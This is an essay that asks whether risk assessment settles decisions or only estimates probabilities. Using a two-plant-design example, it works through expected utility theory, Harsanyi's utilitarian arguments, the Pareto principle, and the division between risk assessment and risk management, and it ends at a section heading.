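# Does risk assessment tell us what to do, or only how likely the outcomes are?

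## What a risk assessment says and what remains to be decided

Risk assessment means estimating which harms an activity may cause, how likely they are and how severe they would be. Engineers do it for reactors and chemical plants, toxicologists for solvents and food additives, and regulators use the results when they write safety rules. The result is often a single number. For example, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk assessment* (1998), the average member of the public has about a 4 in a million chance each year of dying from cancer caused by normal lifetime exposure to dichloromethane, a common solvent.

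People disagree about what follows from a number like that. Some think such estimates, combined with the theory of rational choice, identify one right decision. Others think 4 in a million is neither acceptable nor unacceptable until someone makes a moral judgement about what matters, who may be exposed and how cautious to be. The disagreement is hard to follow without a few terms, starting with "risk", which can be confusing.

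### The senses of "risk"

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes five technical uses of the word. A risk can be an unwanted event that may or may not happen, as lung cancer is for smokers. It can be the cause of such an event, as when we call smoking a health risk. It can be the probability of such an event, as when we say that the risk of a smoking-related disease shortening a smoker's life is about 50%. It can also be the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. If severity is measured in deaths, the risk of an accident is the number of deaths to expect from it on average. Finally, decision theorists speak of a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are known.

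This list is incomplete. Aven (2012), in *The risk concept*, built a new classification to compare the existing definitions. The technical definitions have had almost no effect on ordinary speech. If an engineer reports that the risk from a plant is small and a neighbour answers that it is a terrible risk, both may therefore be right, because the engineer means probability multiplied by severity and the neighbour means a possible accident.

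Probability times severity is the sense of risk that matters most for what follows. It entered risk analysis with the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor of nuclear engineering, directed the team that estimated the danger to the public from accidents at commercial reactors. About fifty such plants were running in the United States and none had yet released a significant amount of radioactivity, so the team had no accidents to count. It had to break each conceivable accident into a chain of more ordinary failures of equipment and people, estimate how often each failure occurs, and combine the estimates. The team defined risk as the frequency of an event multiplied by the magnitude of its consequences, and illustrated this with car accidents. Americans had about 15 million car accidents in 1971, and one in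 300 was fatal. That makes some 50,000 deaths a year or, spread over 200 million people, a yearly chance of death of 2.5 in 10,000 for the average person.

The idea behind the formula is much older than the name. Rechard's *Historical Relationship Between Performance Assessment for Radioactive Waste Disposal and Other Types* traces it to the 1660s, when sellers of annuities and insurance learned to calculate a premium by multiplying the frequency of death at a given age by the sum they would have to pay. At about the same time, Antoine Arnauld and others at the monastery of Port-Royal wrote that people ought to fear a harm in proportion to its probability as well as its gravity. Other measures have since come into use. Investors often use the variance of their returns (roughly, how widely the returns scatter around the average), and for radioactive waste the US Environmental Protection Agency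 has required the full range of possible consequences and their probabilities.

Unlike the Port-Royal sentence, the 1975 formula contains no "ought". Rasmussen's team took care not to judge whether the risks of nuclear power were acceptable, and left that decision to "a broader segment of society".

### Expected value, utility and rational choice

The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's size times its probability, where size is something one can count, such as deaths, money or years of life. If a coin toss pays €100 on heads and nothing on tails, its expected value is €50, though no single toss pays that amount. Expected deaths are also averages, so they can be fractions. Rasmussen's team remarked that a fraction of a death has no physical meaning but is useful in calculation.

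Many people would sell that coin toss for less than €50. To make sense of them, decision theorists use *utility*, a number for how good or bad an outcome is, which need not be proportional to deaths or money. Suppose somebody thinks the toss worth exactly €30. On the usual account, that person gives €30 half the utility of €100. *Expected utility* is then the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. Writing p for probability and u for utility, the expected utility of a choice with three possible outcomes is

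p(x₁)·u(x₁) + p(x₂)·u(x₂) + p(x₃)·u(x₃).

For the person in the example, the toss and the certain €30 have the same expected utility, although the toss has the higher expected value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one doubt about describing people this way is that how cautious they are and how much they value money seem to be separate things, but the utility numbers combine them.

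The standard theory of rational choice is the rule that one should choose the option with the highest expected utility. It is a theory of *instrumental rationality*, that is, of choosing suitable means to one's ends, whatever the ends are. A company that cares only about profit and a charity that cares only about lives can both follow the rule perfectly. Neither will learn from it what to care about. That takes a *value judgement*, a judgement about what is good, bad, fair or permissible. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes the usual division of labour. Moral philosophy says how good or bad the outcomes would be if they were certain, and decision theory works out from this how to value a gamble among them, without adding any values of its own. (Hansson thinks this badly wrong.)

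All these calculations need probabilities, which are rarely as firm as they look. A decision is made *under uncertainty* when the probabilities are unknown or only partly known, for example when we know only that the chance of rain is between 10% and 40%. Strictly speaking, the only clear cases of decisions under risk, where the probabilities are known, involve textbook dice and coins. A firm with a long record of how often a component fails comes close, but for a new type of component it has only an expert's estimate. Treating the probabilities as known in such a case is a choice to simplify, and often a sensible one.

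### Two designs for a plant

Suppose that a company is going to build a plant and has two designs, equal in cost and output. Over the life of the plant, Design A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills one person. Design B has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that kills fifty. (The figures come from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.) The expected deaths are

- Design A: 1/1,000 × 1 = 0.001
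- Design B: 1/100,000 × 50 = 0.0005

Design B has half the expected deaths of Design A and is a hundred times less likely to have an accident. A's only advantage so far is that its worst accident is much smaller. Does it follow that the company should build B?

That conclusion follows if the company's only aim is to minimize expected deaths. But no one can derive that aim from the figures alone, and people who would rather build A may disagree with the calculation at quite different points.

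They may disagree about how bad the outcomes are. The sum above treats fifty deaths as exactly fifty times as bad as one, but somebody might think them worse than that, say because an accident of that size could destroy a village. Since B's accident is a hundredth as probable as A's, A becomes the better choice once fifty deaths count as more than a hundred times as bad as one. If one death has a utility of −1 and fifty deaths have a utility of −150, the expected utilities are −0.001 for A and −0.0015 for B, so the company maximises expected utility by building A. If fifty deaths have a utility of −50 instead, it does so by building B. The theory requires the company to use whichever figure it adopts consistently, but does not determine which figure to adopt. They may also disagree about which harms to count. When Rasmussen's team compared reactors with fires, dam failures and air crashes,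 it counted only deaths soon after the accident. It estimated later cancers separately because nobody had comparable figures for the other accidents. That is a fair reason, but a reader who is most concerned about cancer will want a different comparison.

Two people who agree that fifty deaths are exactly fifty times as bad as one can still disagree about how to combine badness with probability. One takes the average and builds Design B. The other gives the worst outcome more weight than its probability alone would give it, and builds Design A. This second way of choosing violates expected utility theory. Critics see that as a fault in the theory, because taking special care to avoid large disasters is common and seems reasonable. A defender can reply that the caution is mistaken. Averages matter more over many repetitions, but the company is building only one plant. A country that built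 100,000 of these plants would expect 100 deaths with Design A or 50 with Design B. Even then, B would be something of a gamble, because if accidents are independent, there is about a 26% chance of two or more, and so of at least 100 deaths.

Rasmussen's team encountered this attitude to disasters in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission study. It compared an accident that happens every year and kills one person with an accident that happens once in 10,000 years and kills 10,000. Both average one death a year, but the team observed that society is generally more averse to the large accident. The team suspected that people treat any possible disaster as if it were likely. If so, they are mistaken about probability, and better information should correct the mistake. But people could also have this attitude because they think a large disaster is disproportionately bad, because they are extra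 cautious about the worst case, or because they don't believe anyone can know what happens once in 10,000 years. We can't tell from the attitude alone which of these explanations is right, and only the first clearly involves an error.

The expected deaths are 0.001 for Design A and 0.0005 for Design B whoever the victims would be, but who they are can matter to the choice. Suppose that the one person whom Design A might kill is the night operator, who knows the danger and is paid extra for it, while the fifty whom Design B might kill are families living beyond the fence, whom no one has asked. Consent then counts in favour of A. But the operator's chance of death is 1 in 1,000 and each neighbour's is only 1 in 100,000, so anyone who wants to minimize the greatest risk to any one person has a reason to build B. Real averages also leave out how risk is distributed. About 1 American in 10,000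 died from a fall in 1967, but almost three-quarters of the dead were 65 or older, so the average was too low for the old and too high for everyone else. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the fair distribution of risks, free and informed consent, and the rights of future generations among the ethical questions that a risk assessment can raise.

The estimates may also be wrong, and no one can check a probability of 1 in 100,000 by watching one plant. If the true probability for Design B were twice the estimate, the two designs would have the same expected deaths. Rasmussen's team put the uncertainty in its own accident probabilities at about a factor of five in either direction. An underestimate of that size would mean Design B had 0.0025 expected deaths, two and a half times as many as A. The team argued that errors of a factor of ten or more are often acceptable in a risk assessment.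 That is reasonable when comparing reactors with dangers that the team estimated to be some 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people, but it doesn't help in choosing between A and B.

Risk assessors cannot put a probability on every danger. The Reactor Safety Study team could not cover sabotage fully because it found no convincing way to estimate the probability. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a forerunner from 1957, which estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill up to 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then oversaw nuclear power, thought the chance of such an accident was about one in a million per reactor per year, but conceded that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would. Its successor, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, now combines calculated probabilities with engineers' qualitative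 judgement when it regulates.

### The rival answers

Some hold that rational choice theory settles the choice between A and B. Once the company has its utilities and probabilities, it should pick the design with the higher expected utility, and choosing the other would be inconsistent. A more modest view, reflected in the official distinction between assessing risks and managing them, is that scientists supply the probabilities and someone else, perhaps a regulator or the public, supplies the values. Hansson and others reply that no calculation from probabilities and utilities can determine the moral status of a risk, because it matters who imposes the risk on whom, and on what terms. Still others hold that rationality permits more than one attitude to risk, so two companies that agree on every probability and utility may both be rational even if one builds A and the other builds B.

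Asking whether risk assessment tells us what to do or only how likely the outcomes are is too narrow, because it combines two separate questions, whether the numbers are enough and whether there is one right answer. A person can think that the numbers are not enough and still believe that moral argument leads to a single answer. The philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both argued in this spirit. Each asked what social order people would choose before knowing their own place in it. Harsanyi let them assume that their chance of landing in any position equals the share of the population that holds it, and concluded that they would choose the order with the highest expected utility. Rawls allowed them no probabilities, and concluded that they would make the worst position as good as possible. They reached different rules, but each offered his as the one that reasoning supports.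 A person can also believe that rational choice theory is the only guide and that it permits several choices. On that view, the company may build either plant, and no further argument will show that it chose wrongly. And if Harsanyi was right, the rule of maximising expected utility is itself the conclusion of a moral argument, so someone who builds B because of the calculation may be acting on a moral view as much as someone who refuses to.

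## The view that rational choice theory settles the decision

People who hold that rational choice theory settles the choice between the two designs think the company needs a consistent set of preferences as well as the accident probabilities. Once it has both, they think, building the wrong design is a mistake in reasoning, like an error in addition.

One defence of this view is based on what happens on average over many decisions, and another on consistency. They support slightly different rules.

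### Averages over many cases

The appeal to averages works best where accidents are common, because chance variations then largely cancel out. Hansson gives the example of a region that can expect 300 traffic deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. If the calculations are correct, about 100 more people a year will die if belts are optional. If each death is independent of the others, the probability that a year with compulsory belts brings at least as many deaths as a year with optional belts is less than 1 in 10,000. A minister who wants fewer deaths hardly needs a theory of rationality here, because the option with the lower expected number of deaths will almost certainly have the lower actual number.

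This does not hold for rare accidents. Hansson compares a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills fifty people with a 1 in 10 chance of an accident that kills one. The expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1. But someone who makes this choice only once will probably see no accident either way, and cannot know which option would turn out to kill fewer people. Hansson concludes that there is no compelling reason to maximise expected utility in such an isolated decision. The same applies to the company with its single plant.

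A defender can reply that hardly any decision is isolated. If a regulator maximises expected utility in decisions about every piece of safety equipment in cars, the total harm from technical failures should fall, even though most of the individual decisions will never make a visible difference. Hansson accepts this, and adds that the larger the group of decisions, the larger the accidents that will average out within it. But the groups have to be small enough to manage, and somebody has to decide what goes in each one. Officials may give the protection of workers from radiation a different priority depending on whether they group it with other radiation hazards or with other hazards at work. Some harms, such as a nuclear war, are too big to average out in any group, even if everyone on Earth maximised expected utility in every decision.

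So the long-run argument works well for seat belts but poorly for severe reactor accidents. This is a problem because Rasmussen's team introduced the formula for those accidents.

### Consistent preferences

The appeal to consistency does not depend on repetition. It comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. They assumed only that a person's preferences among gambles satisfy a few conditions, or axioms. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a version with four:

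- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, the person likes the first at least as much as the second, or the second at least as much as the first.
- *Transitivity*: if the person likes a first gamble at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, then the person likes the first at least as much as the third.
- *Independence*: if the person prefers one gamble to another, mixing the same chance of some third gamble into both does not change the preference.
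- *Continuity*: if the person prefers a first gamble to a second and the second to a third, then some mixture of the first and third is better than the second, and some other mixture of them is worse.

The person must also treat a gamble in several stages as equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall chances.

Why should anyone obey these axioms? The usual argument for transitivity is that people who prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea would pay a little for each swap around the circle, and end up with the drink they started with and less money. Independence is the axiom that does most of the work, and a small gamble shows what it demands. Take the person who thinks that a coin toss for €100 is worth exactly €30. Offered a choice between the toss and €40 in cash, this person takes the cash. Now suppose that someone first rolls a die. On a six, the person gets whichever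 of the two he or she has picked in advance, and on any other number gets nothing. Independence requires the person to pick the cash again, and so to prefer a 1 in 6 chance of €40 to a 1 in 12 chance of €100. After all, on five faces of the die the pick makes no difference, and on the sixth the person faces a choice that he or she has already made. A side dish can spoil a main course because we eat both, but nobody ever receives two prizes from the same gamble. (Many people violate the axiom all the same, in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, and some philosophers think them rational.)

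Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a way to assign a utility to every outcome so that the person prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. This is a *representation theorem*. The preferences determine the utilities completely, except for the zero point and the unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Because the preferences come first and the utilities only represent them, the theorem is not advice to people who already know their utilities and wonder what to do with them. A person can satisfy the axioms without calculating anything.

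The company can give no deaths a utility of 0 and one death a utility of −1. To find the utility of fifty deaths, it asks the managers what chance of fifty deaths they would consider exactly as bad as one death for certain. If they answer 1 in 50, then fifty deaths have a utility of −50, and the managers are committed to Design B. We can show this without adding up utilities by replacing the one death in Design A with the gamble that the managers consider equally bad. A 1 in 1,000 chance of one death then becomes a 1/1,000 × 1/50 = 1 in 50,000 chance of fifty deaths. Design B has a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths, which is half as large, so the managers contradict themselves if they still build A. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, the whole theory comes from repeating this procedure of swapping things of equal value and then simplifying the probabilities.

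This argument applies to a single plant as well as to 100,000, but it assumes that the company knows the probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage removed that assumption in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He started from a person's preferences among acts whose results depend on unknown facts, such as whether a valve will fail. His central axiom, the sure-thing principle, resembles independence. The principle implies that if a businessman would buy a property on learning that the Republicans will win the next election, and also on learning that the Democrats will, he should buy it without waiting for the result. Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy this and several other axioms, there is a utility for each outcome and a probability for each event such that the person prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

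The probabilities in Savage's theorem are degrees of belief, which a person's choices reveal. Suppose you can choose between winning €100 if the valve fails this year and winning €100 if a card drawn from a full pack is the ace of spades. If you choose the valve, you think its failure is more probable than 1 in 52, and further bets can narrow the figure down. You can make this choice even if nobody has ever built such a valve. Harsanyi embraced this result, writing in 1955 that a rational man must act as if he assigned numerical probabilities to all the hypotheses, even if he lacks the facts to do so objectively (quoted by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk). In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, Harsanyi (1978) called postulates of this kind "absolutely inescapable" for policy decisions.

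The drawback of this generality is that two engineers can both satisfy Savage's axioms and still disagree about the probabilities. If one thinks Design B has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident and the other thinks it has a 1 in 20,000 chance, they may build different plants, and the axioms give neither of them a reason to change.

### How bad are fifty deaths?

Suppose, however, that the managers had answered 1 in 200. The expected utilities are then −0.001 for Design A and −0.002 for Design B, and building B would be a mistake. The axioms do not favour either answer, and almost any set of values can satisfy them. Buchak (2017) points out in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* that someone who prefers the destruction of the world to the scratching of a finger may be coherent. She thinks such a person is unreasonable, as most of us do, but checking their preferences for consistency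 is not enough to show it.

The managers do not need to answer the question. If they prefer A, we can infer that they think fifty deaths more than 100 times as bad as one, and that view is not inconsistent. The theory then requires their later decisions to be consistent with it. Suppose that they later have the money to eliminate either a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills fifty or a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that kills one. Having built A, they must eliminate the chance of the larger accident, although that prevents only 0.005 expected deaths and the alternative prevents 0.01. Managers who dislike this conclusion have a reason to reconsider the plant, and many organisations would benefit from such guidance. But the managers could also restore consistency by changing their minds about the second decision, and the theory does not favour either change.

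Risk analysts usually avoid the question by making utility proportional to something they can count, such as deaths. According to Hansson, all the major kinds of technological risk analysis do this. The long-run argument supports proportionality for seat belts, where the aim is to have fewer deaths in total. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument covers single disasters, which the long-run argument does not, but it doesn't support proportionality. So neither argument shows that rationality requires the company to minimise expected deaths.

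Sometimes the scale hardly matters because one option is far better. Bernard Cohen, of the University of Pittsburgh, writes in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis for a High-Level Radioactive Waste Repository* (2003) that the main use of a probabilistic risk analysis is to let people compare the health effects of competing technologies. He made a stronger claim in an earlier conference paper, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis (PRA) for a High Level Radioactive Waste Repository* (2001), calling such analysis "the only meaningful way" to evaluate how risky a technology is, because it makes a rational comparison possible.

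His example was difficult because nuclear waste stays dangerous for so long. The US Department of Energy's model of a proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada had 177 uncertain variables, so honest scientists could disagree about the risk by orders of magnitude. Cohen instead calculated the risk for an average American site, assuming that experts with enough money can find a place at least as safe as one picked at random. He estimated how many people would die of cancer if people ate all the waste, and then how likely an atom of waste is to end up in somebody's stomach. He put that chance at about one in a trillion per year, based on how fast groundwater dissolves ordinary rock 600 metres down and how much of that water people swallow. Over millions of years, this comes to 0.02 deaths for each gigawatt-year of electricity. By his estimate, the wastes from burning coal cause about 90,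 with some 30 from air pollution and similar numbers from carcinogenic chemicals and from uranium released into the ground. Cohen concluded that nuclear waste is thousands of times less harmful, "which surely makes its risks acceptable".

Because the ratio is 4,500 to 1, someone could think a death from nuclear waste a hundred times as bad as a death from coal and still agree with Cohen's ranking, so people with very different values can use his result. In the choice between A and B, the ratio is only 2 to 1. Cohen's estimate is less secure than the 4,500 to 1 ratio suggests, because it applies to waste that has been turned into glass, while the United States planned to bury spent fuel rods. Cohen admitted that nobody had properly investigated whether groundwater would dissolve the rods faster. Being much safer than coal is also not the same as being acceptable. Cohen gets from one to the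 other by treating coal as the principal alternative, so a third option would require a new comparison. Apostolakis (2003) makes a milder case for the same kind of analysis in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, arguing that it complements traditional safety methods and that peer review is an essential part of it.

### Harsanyi's two arguments

To show that the company ought to build B, a defender needs a reason to count fifty deaths as exactly fifty times as bad as one death, and Harsanyi's work provides such a reason. Mongin and Pivato (2018) recall in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that when Harsanyi began, economists who studied social choice usually assumed that the people ranking the alternatives knew for certain what the alternatives were. Harsanyi instead built his theory of social welfare on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of gambles.

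His argument of 1953 takes only a few lines. Suppose that we have to compare two distributions of welfare, an example that comes from Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*. In one, Ann and Bob both have 2 units. In the other, Ann has 4 and Bob has none. To judge impartially, imagine an observer who will become either Ann or Bob, with an equal chance of each, and will take over that person's tastes along with his or her circumstances. For the observer, each distribution is now a gamble. A rational observer ranks gambles by expected utility, which is 2 for the equal distribution and ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 for the unequal one. The distributions are therefore equally good. With n people the observer has a 1/n chance of being each of them, so the expected utility is

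(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n,

which is the average utility of the population. If the number of people is fixed, whatever maximises the average also maximises the total. The observer needs no benevolence to reach this utilitarian conclusion, only self-interest and ignorance of who he or she will be.

The same reasoning applies to the plant. Suppose that all its possible victims live in a town of 1,000 people. An observer who is equally likely to be any of them has a 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000 chance of dying because of Design A. With Design B the chance is 1/100,000 × 50/1,000 = 1 in 2,000,000. The observer chooses B, and has no selfish reason to mind that 49 other people would die in the same accident.

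Rawls would not let the people in his version have any probabilities. But there may be a deeper disagreement. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, locates it in the continuity axiom, which looks like the most harmless of the four. Continuity implies that a small enough chance of a terrible life is worth taking for a modest gain. People who will not accept any chance of slavery in exchange for a somewhat higher income reject the axiom, so Harsanyi's argument does not apply to them. Most of us do accept small chances of death for small gains, for instance when we drive across town to a cheaper shop.

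The 1955 argument, the aggregation theorem, does not use the observer. Its premises are that each person's evaluations of gambles satisfy the axioms, that the moral evaluation of gambles also satisfies them, and that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall (and better overall if it is also better for someone). Economists call the last premise the *ex ante Pareto principle*, "ex ante" because it concerns people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome.

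Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs little more than coin tosses. Measure Ann's utility from 0 for her worst outcome to 1 for her best, and do the same for Bob. Write V(a, b) for the moral value of an outcome in which Ann's utility is a and Bob's is b, and set V(0, 0) at 0. Now compare two tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann a and Bob b, and tails gives them both 0. In the second, heads gives Ann a and Bob 0, and tails gives Ann 0 and Bob b. Ann has a 50% chance of a either way, and Bob has a 50% chance of b either way. The tosses are equally good for each of them and so, by the Pareto principle, equally good overall. Since moral value also follows expected utility,

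½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b),

and therefore V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b). By the definition of her scale, Ann thinks a outcome with utility a exactly as good as a chance a of her best outcome. If Bob gets 0 in any case, the moral evaluation must agree with hers, so V(a, 0) is a times V(1, 0). The same holds for Bob. If we write w for V(1, 0) and v for V(0, 1), the result is

V(a, b) = w·a + v·b.

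Moral value is a weighted sum of the two people's utilities. If we also assume that swapping their levels of well-being makes no moral difference, we can measure both utilities on one scale and give them equal weight.

To apply the theorem to disasters, suppose each person's utility is 1 if they survive and 0 if they die. In the first toss Ann and Bob live or die together, and in the second exactly one of them dies. Each has a 50% chance of dying in both tosses, so the theorem makes the tosses equally bad, which means two deaths are exactly twice as bad as one. By the same reasoning, fifty deaths are fifty times as bad as one. The managers who answered "1 in 200" satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but if each person's utility depends only on whether that person survives, they cannot also accept the Pareto principle.

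Harsanyi wrote in *Rationality, Choice, and Morality* (Social Research, 1977) that modern decision theory had made ethics "an organic part of the general theory of rational behavior". Within this general theory, decision theory proper covers one person's pursuit of his or her own aims, game theory covers several people who each pursue their own, and ethics covers the rational pursuit of society's common interests. In a 1955 passage quoted in Ben West's *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* (2020), Harsanyi even held that averaging utilities follows from rational impersonal preferences "without any additional ethical postulates".

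That is true only because an ethical assumption is already built into the word "impersonal". Rational choice theory explains why the observer should take an average, but not why people who know who they are should judge as if they might be anybody. A selfish factory owner who lives far from the plant violates none of the axioms, and another contributor to the same issue of *Social Research* wrote that nobody had yet shown egoism to be inconsistent. The Pareto principle is also a moral assumption, though a modest one. Harsanyi's achievement was to show how little morality we need to add to rational choice theory to get a definite answer.

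The economist Amartya Sen objected that the answer is less utilitarian than it looks, because the theorem concerns utilities derived from preferences among gambles, and these need not be proportional to well-being. Suppose that utility is the square root of well-being. If Ann and Bob have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other none, total well-being is the same, but the utilities add up to only about 3.2. The theorem then favours equality. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen, but they still think the theorem important because it links the right attitude to inequality to the right attitude to risk. Anyone who thinks it better for Ann to have 5 units for certain than an even chance of 10 or nothing must also prefer Ann and Bob having 5 each to one having 10 and the other none. The objection matters less for the two plants than it does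 for incomes. If the only possible outcomes are life and death, and everyone has equally much to lose, the shape of the utility curve makes no difference, and the sum of utilities depends only on the number of survivors.

### What the people at risk would prefer

The Pareto principle also gives a shorter argument against Design A, one that doesn't require adding up lives. Suppose the same fifty people work at the plant whichever design the company builds, and an accident with Design A would kill one of them at random. Each worker's chance of dying is then 1/1,000 × 1/50 = 1 in 50,000 with A and 1 in 100,000 with B. If the workers want to survive, all fifty prefer B. If managers build A because they count fifty deaths as 200 times as bad as one death, they overrule every person they are trying to protect.

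This complaint is hard to answer, and Nebel makes a similar one about choosing between policies by a rule that gives extra weight to bad outcomes for society as a whole. Under such a rule, a policy can count as worse because it is riskier for society, even though it is no riskier for any individual, so it is unclear whom the caution protects.

One possible answer is that A may be better for some of the survivors, who have preferences too. An accident that kills fifty people from one village may close the school and leave children with no relatives to take them in, whereas fifty separate deaths around the country would not. But this reply needs evidence about the effects of large accidents, and it doesn't by itself justify a figure of 200.

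The workers may also care about more than their own odds. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, describes 1,000 people who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying within a year. In one case their fates are independent, as with heart disease. In the other, a single event will kill all of them or none. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, and people who care only about surviving would pay the same to remove either risk. But they might dislike so many deaths from one cause, or prefer that each person have a separate chance rather than share a common fate. Linnerooth-Buyer remarks that analysts usually accept the dislike of large numbers of deaths as consistent with rational choice but attack it as unethical, since it seems to value lives more when people lose them together. Analysts tend to call the dislike of a common fate irrational, though it may be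 easier to defend ethically.

If the fifty workers would rather run a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying alone than a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying with all their friends, the Pareto principle favours Design A. Defenders of calculation are divided on this. Linnerooth-Buyer cites the economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi, who want public policy to save as many lives as possible with the money available. She shows that this aim can conflict with ordinary benefit-cost analysis, which measures benefit by people's own preferences. The two agree only if people mainly want the best chance of survival. Two analysts may therefore both apply expected utility correctly and recommend different designs, because one minimises deaths and the other follows preferences.

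Another objection is to the Pareto principle itself. In another of Nebel's examples, a policy gives Ann and Bob 3 units of welfare each, and the alternative is a coin toss that gives one of them 8 and the other nothing. Each has a higher expected welfare with the toss, 4 instead of 3. But a planner who cares about equality knows before the coin lands that the toss will leave one of them with nothing. Some philosophers therefore apply the Pareto principle only to outcomes that are certain, which lets the planner refuse the toss even though Ann and Bob would choose it.

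When the two designs endanger different people, there may be no unanimous preference. Design A might kill the night operator and Design B might kill fifty neighbours, so the operator is safer with B and the neighbours are safer with A. By Harsanyi's theorem, B is still the better choice if all their lives have equal weight. But the company can no longer tell the neighbours that they would choose B themselves. It has to tell them that B adds less danger for them than it removes for the operator, and they may reasonably ask why that entitles the company to put them at risk.

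## The view that science supplies the probabilities and others supply the values

The company cannot use rational choice theory to choose which plant to build until somebody decides how bad fifty deaths are, and how much the operator's safety counts against the neighbours'. Engineers have no special knowledge for making these judgements. This suggests that engineers should estimate the chance of an accident, and people who can speak for those affected (a regulator, a minister or the neighbours themselves) should decide whether the chance is worth taking.

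This division of labour has three attractions. People who live near a plant cannot calculate how often a valve fails, but they know better than any engineer what they would give up to be safer. The division also leaves value judgements to ministers, whom voters can remove, rather than to toxicologists. And people who disagree about nuclear power can still use the same accident figures if they trust that whoever produced them was not trying to win the argument.

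The US National Research Council made this arrangement part of official practice with a 1983 report on how federal agencies assess risks. The report distinguished risk assessment from *risk management*, in which officials consider the scientists' estimate along with costs and political concerns, then choose a policy. The council wanted agencies to keep the two activities distinct but not to move them into separate organisations.

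This view assumes that scientists can estimate the probabilities without making value judgements of their own. Philosophers have argued about that assumption since the 1950s.

### One probability, many decisions

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, defended this view with the example of a batch of polio vaccine. A laboratory tests a sample and finds no live virus, so the whole batch is probably safe. A doctor may want to give the vaccine to children and a vet may want to give it to pet monkeys, and the evidence could be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. Accepting the batch would then fail the doctor, and applying the strictest standard to everybody doesn't help, because rejecting the batch would fail the vet. Jeffrey concluded that the laboratory should tell both of them how probable it is that the batch is safe and let each decide,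 rather than accept or reject the batch itself.

A little algebra shows how one probability can serve them both. Let *p* be the probability that a hazard is real, *a* the cost of a precaution that turns out to be needless, and *b* the cost of failing to take one that was needed. Taking the precaution is a mistake only if there is no hazard, so its expected cost is (1 − p)·a. Waiting is a mistake only if there is a hazard, so its expected cost is p·b. The precaution is therefore the better choice when p·b is greater than (1 − p)·a, which is to say when

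p > a/(a + b).

Two people may agree about all the evidence, and that the probability of a hazard is 0.2, but still have reason to act differently. If one of them thinks a missed hazard is nine times as bad as a needless precaution, she should act whenever the probability is above 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so she should act here. If the other thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, his threshold is 0.5 and he should wait.

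In the vaccine example, the precaution is to throw the batch away. Suppose there is a 1 in 500 chance that it contains live virus. If the vet thinks infecting the monkeys would be 50 times as bad as wasting a good batch, the vet's threshold is 1 in 51, and the monkeys get the vaccine. If the doctor thinks infecting the children would be 10,000 times as bad, the doctor's threshold is 1 in 10,001, and the doctor throws the batch away. The laboratory can estimate the chance of live virus without knowing either ratio.

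Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, retells the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's example of what such advice might sound like. If seismologists think there is a 5% chance of a strong earthquake in the next few days, they should tell people to leave home if staying through an earthquake would be at least 20 times as bad as leaving for nothing, rather than sound the all-clear. (The formula gives the same answer. A threshold of 0.05 means that b is 19 times a, but b is only the extra harm of staying rather than leaving, so the full harm of staying is 20 times a.) Scientists also have a selfish reason to prefer this kind of advice. An Italian court sentenced members of an expert panel to six years in prison over reassurances they gave before the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, although a higher court later acquitted all but one of them.

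The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that scientists do accept hypotheses, but that accepting a hypothesis means deciding what to believe, not what to do. Somebody can believe that the ice on a lake is thick enough to skate on and still stay off it, because drowning is so much worse than missing an afternoon's skating. On Henschen's account, Levi's scientist seeks only the truth, has no preferred answer, and regards all mistakes as equally bad. When the evidence is too weak, this scientist suspends judgement. The scientist must still choose how much evidence to demand, but Levi thought this choice reflected caution in the search for truth, not concern about practical results.

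Henschen points out that Jeffrey and Levi cannot both be right, because Jeffrey's scientist never accepts anything. Jeffrey's version is more useful to a regulator, because a scientist who suspends judgement might put the probability of harm at 0.02 or at 0.4, and a regulator with a threshold of 0.1 needs to know which.

### When is the evidence strong enough?

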